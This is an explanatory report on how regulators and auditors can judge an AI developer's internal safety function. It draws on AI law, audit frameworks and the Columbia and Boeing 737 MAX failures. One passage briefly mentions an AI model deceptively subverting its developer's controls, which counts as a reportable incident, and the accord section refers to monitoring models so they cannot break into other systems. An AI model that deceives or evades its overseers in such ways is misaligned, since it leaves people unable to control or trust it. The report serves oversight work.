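# Judging whether an AI developer's internal safety processes work when hard measurements are scarce

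## What is being judged, who judges it, and why measurements fall short

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, mostly judge for themselves whether those systems are safe. Their employees test each model for dangerous abilities, write the risk assessment, propose safeguards and advise on release. A developer's safety function is the people and procedures inside the company that assess risk and can delay, change or stop training, internal use or release. An oversight body is any outside or independent party that judges the safety function: a regulator, an auditor, an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the developer) or an independent committee of the board.

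Banking, aviation, nuclear power and health care have long had this kind of supervision, but it is very new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. Part of the difficulty is that the overseer assesses the danger indirectly. The developer's staff study technical questions, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and the overseer has to decide how far to rely on those staff, usually with less expertise and far less information than they have.

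### Where the safety function sits

The three-lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, is the usual way to describe who is responsible for risk inside a large company. The first line is the teams that build and run the product, who create the risk and have to control it day to day. The second line is the risk and safety teams, who set limits, run their own tests and challenge the builders. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board so that managers cannot suppress its findings.

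In an AI developer, the builders are the researchers and engineers who train models and the product teams who ship them. The safety function consists mostly of the risk and safety teams and whatever procedure allows their advice to stop a launch. This division fits an AI developer less neatly than a bank, because much safety work is research and the group that designs a safeguard may also measure how well it works.

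In an invented but typical release, a developer is training a model that it expects to be better than the last at finding flaws in software. Before training ends, the builders write a first risk assessment. In it, they name cyberattack as the main concern and cite the threshold in the company's published safety framework above which the company has promised extra safeguards. The safety team then tests several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The results are just under the threshold. Somebody must now judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, and whether a result this close to the threshold is a reason to proceed or to test again.

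Outside evaluators run their own tests with the access and time the developer allows. Meanwhile, employees use the model for their daily work, so some of the risk begins before any release. The team building the model adds monitoring and stronger refusals, and the safety team retests it. The head of the safety team then sends the release committee a written recommendation to go ahead, provided that monitoring covers every customer from the first day. The committee also has a launch date to consider, and a senior executive signs off on the release. Some months later, internal auditors may review the file to check whether the tests came before the decision, whether anyone moved the threshold after seeing the results, and whether the monitoring was in place on the first day.

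### The terms

A safety function is captured when its conclusions are skewed towards the commercial interests of the people it is meant to check. In the release above, the safety team would be captured if it raised the threshold to spare the product team a delay. A safety function is negligent when it fails to work with reasonable care, even though nobody has skewed its conclusions. For example, a negligent team might copy the previous model's risk assessment and change only the name. The published result may look the same in both cases.

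A delegated function is a safety judgement that a public authority leaves to a company's own staff but supervises. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's engineers approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. AI companies have mostly taken on these judgements by default, because no public authority was making them before.

Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other aims. One sign of it is whether an engineer who finds an odd test result the night before a launch expects thanks or trouble for reporting it.

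A soft signal is evidence that does not come as a reliable number, such as a remark, a resignation, a delay or a missing document. One example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings, with a different reason for each. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, while OpenAI cites a breach of trust that it has not described.

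### Who can oversee the work at the end of 2026

The European Union holds the broadest powers. Its AI Act binds every company that has used at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

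OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice to show compliance. Meta declined, and has to prove by other means that its measures are adequate. The Code is unusually relevant to an overseer because it includes duties about the safety function itself. Signatories must let staff challenge risk decisions, keep channels open for concerns, give risk teams adequate resources, keep risk staff independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. They must also bring in qualified external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. The Commission can check the length of access much more easily than it can confirm from documents that risk staff are independent and have good incentives.

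California's SB 53 relies on the developer's own promises. A company that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and is legally bound to follow it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or disclose them to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which the public never sees. SB 53 also protects risk staff who report dangers.

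New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to the California law, but with a more detailed framework and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so an outsider must also examine whether the developer does what it has promised.

At the federal level almost everything is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sums up as corporate self-policing. The companies agreed to:

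- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from breaking into other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to get faults repaired;
- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to examine the same controls;
- designate an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and sees that the company fixes what they find.

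This is roughly the three-lines model with an outside auditor added, although the Accord combines the safety team and internal audit into one team. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The outside auditor therefore has only the access that its contract with the developer provides.

Much of this oversight system did not yet exist in early December. On 3 December officials met the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) and set dates for building it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to hold a first compliance review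 by the same day. Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

A federal law could still override the state laws. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, as Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The Trump administration has tried to override state rules through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

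The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which cover most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take over both chambers in January, when any bill that has not passed must start again.

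Federal law might go further. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to records, personnel and systems, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

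Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Only the department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Wiblin objects that a stop order would lapse after 45 days and that, in practice, Anthropic would mostly decide for itself when to stop. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part on state laws.

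### Why the numbers do not settle it

A developer's accident record gives these bodies little help in scoring its safety function, because the accidents that matter most are rare and a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose that every release carries the same chance p of a catastrophic failure and that a developer has made n releases without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. A common upper bound on the risk is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is close to 3/n when p is small. Thirty clean releases are therefore compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per release, and it would take about 3,000 to lower the bound to one in a thousand. Clean records also do little to distinguish between developers, since ten clean releases are only about one and a half times as probable from a developer with a 1% risk per release as from one with a 5% risk.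 The record is even weaker evidence in practice, because each new model differs from those that produced it.

Smaller incidents happen more often, which gives an overseer more to count, but the developer does the counting. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company that seldom looks for incidents will report fewer than a careful one. A regulator who ranked companies by reported incidents could easily rate the most negligent one as the safest. The law also leaves room for judgement about what to count. For example, a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls is a reportable incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke deception.

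Test results have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Outside testers only partly solve this, because developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they think that neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

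Measurements are also subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. If a regulator rewards long evaluations, a developer can give testers their twenty business days with an early version of the model and keep changing it afterwards. If the regulator rewards a high number of objections from safety staff, managers can encourage objections to trivial things. Neither requires anyone to lie. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and protect their criteria against gaming. That helps, but a developer that goes through the same audit every year will learn what the auditor looks at.

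Better tests would still measure only the model, not the people who make decisions about it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation by examining one component. They argue that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices acting together, and that a model can do harm without being released outside the company. Two developers could get the same worrying cyber score, and one might hold its model back for six weeks while the other rewrites its threshold. Their safety functions would have little in common despite the identical scores. Scores also go out of date quickly, and an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it.

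Measurements are still useful. Failure on a well-designed test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, and a developer cannot easily dismiss it. The result also becomes evidence about the safety function once the overseer learns who saw it and what the company changed before release.

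## Telling a working safety function from a captured or a negligent one

An overseer who cannot measure a model's danger directly can still check whether its assessors are able to do their job and whether the company acts on their findings. Five criteria cover most of what to check: authority to stop or delay, independence in pay and promotion, enough resources for the workload, early access to information, and visible effect on decisions. The FAA sets similar conditions before it delegates approvals to a manufacturer's staff.

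### The five criteria

To assess authority, the overseer asks who can stop a release, a training run or the internal use of a model without anyone else's consent. "The safety team can raise its concerns with the release committee" fails as an answer, because anyone in the company can raise concerns. Published documents seldom answer the question. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries, and found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The overseer therefore needs the name of the person who holds this power and the date they last used it.

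The independence of safety staff depends mostly on who can reward and punish them. The overseer asks who sets the head of safety's pay, who decides on their promotion, and who could dismiss them. The company fails this test if the answer is the head of product, or if part of the head of safety's bonus depends on launching on time. Having the head of safety report to the board helps, but staff who hold shares in the company still gain from a successful launch.

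An evaluator can judge the safety team's resources by how many assessments it completed in the last quarter, with how many people and how much computing power. If the company is releasing twice as many models as a year ago and the team has not grown, the company fails on resources unless it can explain how each person does twice the work. A large total for "safety spending" does not show that the team has enough resources, because most of the money may go to research.

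American prosecutors already make a similar comparison. The US Justice Department publishes guidance on evaluating the compliance programmes of companies facing criminal enforcement (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, 2024). According to KPMG's *Corporate Compliance* (2024), prosecutors now compare the money and technology available to compliance staff with what the rest of the company has. An overseer could compare computing power in the same way, and Brundage and colleagues include its allocation among the information that auditors should see.

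Information has to arrive while the company can still change its plans. The overseer asks when the safety team first had the version of the model that the company released, and checks whether that left enough time before launch to run the tests. If the tests take three weeks and the team got the final model five days before launch, the company fails this check, even if the team had complete access during those five days.

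Finally, the overseer asks what the company did differently in the past year because its safety staff advised it. The most convincing answer is a decision to give up time or money on their advice. The company fails this test if it can point only to wording changes in its documents. The test can miss a good team that gets problems fixed long before there is anything to object to, but early drafts and test logs would show those fixes.

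### NASA's safety organisation and the loss of Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme did badly on all five criteria, even though it had a safety office, safety procedures and safety staff present at meetings. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. All seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) puts as much blame on NASA's culture and structure as on the foam. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem", but they concluded that this was not true in practice.

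The weakness was at least seventeen years old. In 1986 the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger, recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters office that July, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and space centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported the problem and called for central funding, which NASA did not introduce. A task force in 2002 found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

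In 1996, while NASA was transferring much of its safety work to a contractor, its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that the effort to streamline the programme had not created unacceptable risks. The effects of losing experienced engineers were not yet visible. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the desire to cut costs was eroding risk management.

By 2003 each NASA programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from a space centre, so safety staff's jobs depended on the managers they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. The manager of the shuttle programme had a safety staff of one. The programme's list of hazards included 4,222 that could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers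 for 3,233 of these, which allowed the shuttle to fly despite them, and had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

During Columbia's last flight, the engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without evidence that might have shown it. The foam was also about 400 times larger than the debris their computer model was designed for. The Boeing staff who ran the model were new to the task, and NASA's shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that moving this work to Houston would increase the risk. Safety staff provided no extra oversight.

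The engineers' briefing first took 40 minutes, but it reached the mission managers as a three-minute item. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said little. The Board regarded their silence as a failure of the whole organisation, because the safety staff lacked both the resources and the independent expertise to argue with the programme.

In its *Report Volume I*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create a technical authority with the sole power to waive technical standards, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board predicted that NASA would resist its changes internally, and had no confidence that other repairs would work without them.

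The Aerospace Corporation independently checks US Air Force launches and is under no pressure over schedule or cost. The failure rate was 2.9% for the launches it checked and 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, so independent checking may explain only part of the gap.

### What Commitment 8 of the EU Code covers

On paper, NASA's organisation could have met a good deal of Commitment 8, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with responsibility for risk inside a company. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides it into three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a company to allocate four responsibilities, and a large company can satisfy it by giving:

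- oversight of risk management to a committee of the board or another independent body;
- ownership of the risks to the executives who run research or products;
- support and monitoring, including risk assessments, to an executive who does not run research or products;
- assurance that the system is adequate to someone such as the head of internal audit.

NASA had programme managers who were responsible for the risk and a headquarters safety chief who did not run the shuttle. NASA would have had more trouble meeting Measure 8.2, which requires the company's management to ensure that everyone with these responsibilities has appropriate resources. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture.

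| Criterion | What Commitment 8 covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop or delay | Board-level oversight, and an executive who monitors risk | Any power for that executive to stop or delay a model |
| Independence in pay and promotion | Separation of the monitoring executive from research and products; incentives and "sufficient independence" as signs of a healthy culture | Who sets the pay of safety staff, promotes them or dismisses them |
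| Resources that match the workload | People, money, information and computing power | Any minimum, or any comparison with the number of releases |
| Early access to information | Access to information and knowledge | When that access must begin |
| Visible effect on decisions | Action on internal reports, as a sign of a healthy culture | Any duty to show that advice changed a decision |

The commitment is therefore strongest on resources and weakest on authority. Its provisions on culture are also loose, because the Code lists good incentives, independence and action on reports only as examples of indicators. A company could lack one without clearly breaking the Code. Another example, an anonymous survey that finds staff comfortable raising concerns, is only one of several ways to assess culture. The example on retaliation concerns people who disclose risk information to the authorities,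 not an engineer who objects in a meeting.

Other parts of the Code fill some of the gaps. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the measure does not specify who must decide this. Measure 7.2 requires the company to tell the European AI Office how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It does not specifically require the company to report objections from its own safety staff. However, Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep track of its key risk decisions and provide this information on request. An overseer who wants to know whether the safety staff have any influence will learn more from those decisions than from the organisation chart.

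Companies' own frameworks commit them to less than the Code does. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, with Anthropic highest at 75%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company with an excellent risk officer would still score zero if its framework did not mention the post.

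### Capture, negligence and overload

A safety function that fails some of the criteria may be captured, negligent, or competent but overworked. The overseer needs to know which, because the remedy for one problem can make another worse.

Capture happens when people who want the release have power over the people who assess it. The remedy is to remove their control over the pay, budgets and careers of safety staff, and to stop staff from being pressured to reach or sign conclusions that their own judgement does not support. Extra money alone would only help a captured team write more persuasive justifications.

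A negligent safety function needs clear standards, checks by other experts and, if the staff lack the skill, different people. Giving it more independence could make things worse by removing oversight from managers who might notice the poor work.

A safety team is overloaded when the company makes more releases than the team can assess with the time and computing power it has. The company has to provide more time or computing power, or release less often. If it punishes the team for missing deadlines instead, good staff will leave and the rest will have even more to do.

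A safety team's past assessments can help an overseer tell capture, carelessness and overload apart. The overseer can have independent experts redo parts of a sample of them, then record whether each mistake made the release look safer or more dangerous than it was, and whether the work was ready in time for the decision. If all the mistakes favour release, that suggests capture. Mistakes in both directions suggest carelessness, and good work that arrives late suggests overload.

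Suppose the experts find six mistakes and all six favour release. If a careless team's mistakes are equally likely to go either way, the probability of this is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. If a captured team's mistakes favour release 95% of the time, the probability is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Under these assumptions, the pattern is about 47 times as probable from a captured team as from a careless one.

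Careless mistakes in testing AI models probably favour release more often than not. The European Commission notes in its requirements for evaluation teams that software bugs and refusals by the model can make it look less capable than it is. Copying the previous model's assessment also tends to understate the danger, because the newer model is usually more capable. If 80% of careless mistakes favour release, six out of six will do so 26% of the time, and a captured team is less than three times as likely as a careless one to produce that pattern.

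An overseer can learn more from choices that could easily have gone the other way, such as which results to exclude and which tests to repeat. A team that repeats only the tests with worrying results can skew its conclusions without making any single mistake an expert would notice.

The sample should also include releases that went well and ones the company delayed. An investigation that begins with an accident will mostly find the mistakes that allowed it, and nobody investigates a launch that was late because of a false alarm. The Columbia accident is therefore limited evidence of whether NASA tended to be too cautious or not cautious enough. Its investigators found that the human space flight programme was, in most cases, extremely aggressive in reducing threats to safety.

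NASA still showed evidence of all three problems. A 1988 review found that the written reasons for accepting hazards seemed biased towards proving that the design was safe. The old waivers suggest neglect, and the safety organisation was chronically short of staff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that cost and schedule pressure could unintentionally influence safety discussions, so capture does not require dishonesty.

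The Board was probably right to put independence first, because the shuttle programme controlled the budget that kept its safety staff overstretched. If managers who want a launch can keep a safety team too small to reach its conclusions in time, they do not need to change those conclusions.

### An invented release decision

The invented model from earlier was good at finding flaws in software and scored just under its developer's threshold. Suppose the threshold was 50% on a test of 100 hacking tasks. The safety team first counted 49 solved tasks. It then removed five of these because their solutions were already on the internet, which left 44 out of 95, and reported a score of 46%. The company released the model.

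An outside auditor later finds three mistakes:

- Eight tasks crashed, and the team counted them as failures. When the auditor runs them again, the model solves five.
- A marking error credited the model with two tasks that it had not solved.
- The team removed the five solved tasks with published solutions but kept five failed tasks that had the same defect.

The corrected score is 52% whether the auditor restores the removed tasks or excludes all ten suspect ones. The auditor also finds a good memo in which the safety team identified the crashes and asked for another test, but the memo reached the release committee two days after launch.

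The model is over the threshold, so the company should apply the extra safeguards it promised without waiting to find out what went wrong in its safety team. The late memo suggests that the team was overloaded. Its calendar supports this, since the team received the final model nine days before launch, while it was assessing two others. The crashes favoured release, but broken tests usually do. The marking error counted against release, which is slightly reassuring.

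The removed tasks are more worrying, because someone chose them. The auditor would ask who removed them and whether that person had already seen the score. If a tester checked the solved tasks for signs of cheating and forgot to apply the same rule to the failures, the removal was careless. If the launch manager had complained that morning that the score was too close to 50%, the removal looks more like a result of undue pressure. Earlier releases might help the auditor decide which it was. If the team had removed tasks with published solutions only when a score was close to the threshold, a concern for accuracy would not explain that pattern.

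Even then, three mistakes are too few to support a firm conclusion. A captured team might also never test the ability most likely to delay the launch, which would leave no mistakes to find. The auditor should therefore look for missing tests as well as faulty ones.

A developer that knows how auditors use the direction of mistakes could also plant a few harmless ones on the cautious side. To guard against this, the auditor can check whether each mistake would still change the decision once the others are corrected. Here the crashes would leave the score at 47%, and the removal of the five solved tasks would leave it at 49.5%, so either would change the decision. The marking error would not, since the model would be over the threshold with or without it, so it should do little to reassure the auditor.

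## Supervising delegated safety work: the FAA and Boeing

An auditor who rechecks old assessments reviews the decisions of a developer's safety staff only after they have made them. A public authority can supervise the staff while they work by treating them as its own representatives. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this with aircraft manufacturers for more than fifty years. The arrangement did not prevent two fatal crashes of Boeing aircraft. Since then, outsiders have investigated Boeing's safety staff, and the FAA has taken some work away from them and later given it back.

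### How the delegation works

The FAA approves the design of an American airliner with a type certificate, and each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. The FAA has too few people to make all the checks, and a manufacturer's engineers often know the product better than the agency's do. In 2005 the FAA therefore introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company forms a unit of its own employees to do some of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Boeing holds the authorisation, but a unit member performing a delegated task is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that finished its work in February 2024. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members.

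The company has to show that its product meets the regulations, and the FAA or its representative has to find that it does. For example, one Boeing engineer might design a cargo door and write up the evidence that it is strong enough. A unit member, also a Boeing engineer, would watch the tests, read the evidence and approve the design on the FAA's behalf. Other members inspect parts and finished aircraft in the factory, and the unit can issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep novel or safety-critical ones for itself, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

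Boeing selects the unit members. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2011 that ODA had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving them. Congress changed this after the crashes, and since 2022 new members who work on design certification have needed the FAA's approval.

Boeing also pays the members, promotes them and ranks them for furloughs (temporary unpaid leave). An engineering member's company supervisor controls their pay and career, and helps judge their work for the FAA in an annual audit. In 2021 Boeing separated the people who run the unit from its design engineers and business units. Some engineering members later told the expert panel that they hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

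The FAA decides which tasks on each aircraft programme to delegate, and it approves the manual of procedures that the unit must follow. Teams of FAA staff oversee the unit, and the agency should review the unit's work according to risk before it certifies a design. The FAA renews the whole authorisation for a fixed period, normally five years. It can also fine the company or take back a single task.

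US law defines interference with unit members as either blatant behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence their work, or giving them duties that conflict with that work. Telling an inspector to sign or lose their job clearly fits the first description. Giving an inspector a slightly smaller pay rise after an unwelcome decision does not easily fit either, although it may influence them just as effectively.

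Before the crashes, the FAA had good reason to think that delegation was working. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate too, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. However, that figure covers only US airlines. The two Boeing aircraft that crashed belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, so the crashes didn't affect the US record, even though the FAA had approved the aircraft's design.

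### Warnings before the 737 MAX crashes

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In both, new flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent eighteen months investigating how the aircraft won approval. Its Democratic staff wrote the report and examined delegation only at Boeing, so their conclusions may not apply to other manufacturers. But they had about 600,000 pages of records, and much of what they found comes from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

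The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing as the programme went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%.

The FAA already had reasons to be careful. In 2011 the inspector general found that the agency had not trained its engineers properly for their new enforcement role, and that some of its offices did not track company staff who did their delegated work badly. By 2015 the FAA had thirteen enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over problems such as tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors who falsified records. It also found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had been representing the company instead.

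Boeing settled all thirteen cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it broke the agreement. The two most senior people in its unit also had to stop advocating for the company. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties. The House Committee thought the sums were too small to matter to a company with more than $80 billion in gross profits over roughly the period of the violations.

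Boeing had more direct evidence from a November 2016 survey that asked its unit members about undue pressure. More than 520 took part. Among respondents, 39% believed they had experienced it, and 80% of those said it had happened more than once. If everyone answered the question, about 200 people believed they had been pressured, about 160 of them repeatedly. They blamed the pressure on high workload, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representatives and Boeing's technical experts.

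The House Committee obtained the survey from a whistleblower. When members asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39% at a hearing in October 2019, he replied that 97% of the staff surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But staff can understand a reporting procedure and still be afraid to use it. An overseer would learn more by comparing the survey with the number of reports. If about 200 people felt pressure and only ten reported it, the procedure was not working.

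The survey recorded only what people perceived, and a single result cannot show whether pressure at Boeing was rising or was worse than at other manufacturers. Boeing's chief engineer told the same hearing that the company trained its managers on the subject, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. Still, delegation depends on unit members being independent, and when two in five of them report pressure, the regulator should at least find out which managers and programmes they mean.

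Some important information stayed inside Boeing because no rule required anyone to pass it on, not even the unit members who acted as the FAA's representatives. The House Committee identified several cases in which these members knew something relevant to the safety of the MAX and did not tell the FAA, though some had raised their concerns within the company.

Even when concerns reached the FAA, senior managers there sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, as they did over the rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, 54% of those in aircraft certification thought the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% believed that too much outside influence was affecting safety.

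In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were bypassing procedures to keep to the schedule. He recommended temporarily stopping the production line. The programme head replied the next morning that quality came first, but took more than five weeks to meet him, and Boeing continued to increase production. After the first crash Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board, and he has said that no director replied. The House Committee found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash, but his case shows how Boeing's leaders handled a warning.

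American Machinist reports the FAA's allegation that Boeing pressured unit members at its South Carolina plant from September 2018 to May 2019. That period began about a month before the first crash and ended about two months after the second. According to the FAA's account in Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), managers pushed members to inspect an aircraft that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. When a manager in the unit reported undue pressure, Boeing declined to interview that person for a promotion, although they were highly qualified.

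In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed a penalty of $1,066,655 for the structure of Boeing's unit and the pressure on its members. It proposed a smaller penalty for pressure during the inspection of a 787 in February 2020, almost a year after the second crash. The FAA later announced that Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle both cases. In both, the agency found that the unit members had still done their duty before issuing the certificates. Staff can therefore do honest work under heavy pressure, and evidence of pressure alone does not show that the safety function is captured.

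None of these warnings pointed to MCAS, and they are easier to connect now than in 2016. Boeing had the survey, the internal objections and Pierson's letters, while the FAA had the settlement and the complaints of its own engineers. A right to see every survey of undue pressure would have given the FAA more information, but that would have helped only if its managers had been willing to act on it. The FAA already knew in 2015 that some of its representatives were acting in Boeing's interest, and over the following year it left most of the certification tasks on the MAX with Boeing.

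### The Expert Panel of 2024

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The Act ordered an expert panel to review companies that hold an ODA for large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel began work in March 2023 and took a year. Its review is a useful model for judging an AI developer's safety staff because it relied almost entirely on documents, surveys and conversations.

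The Act also set the mix of members on the Expert Panel. The 24 members included two NASA specialists, five FAA officials, union representatives, airline safety managers, staff of other manufacturers with their own ODAs, two academics and a lawyer. Most knew from experience how an ODA should work. Some also had an interest in the result, such as the manager of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing and the leaders of two unions with members at Boeing.

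Three teams gathered the evidence:

- One read Boeing's documents, which came to more than 4,000 pages and included over 100 policies and procedures.
- Another analysed seven surveys that Boeing and the two unions had already carried out, mostly for what they revealed about staff attitudes.
- The third conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, over eleven weeks. The panel met Boeing staff at six sites or by video, from assembly workers to a member of the board, and it also interviewed FAA employees.

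The panel put the burden of proof on Boeing. It asked for evidence that the company put safety above all other priorities, and concluded that what it received did not match Boeing's description of that commitment. It also asked for measurements showing whether Boeing's reforms of the ODA unit were working. Boeing supplied none, and the panel inferred that nobody there was actively monitoring the reforms. That inference was sensible, because a company that has changed how it protects its safety staff, and cares about the result, would normally check whether the change worked.

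The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its best-known finding is a disconnect between senior managers and other employees. Executives described a "safety journey" with new policies, training and reporting channels, while many employees did not know what the programmes were for and doubted that they would last. Staff distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting system and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Managers who decided on pay and discipline could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

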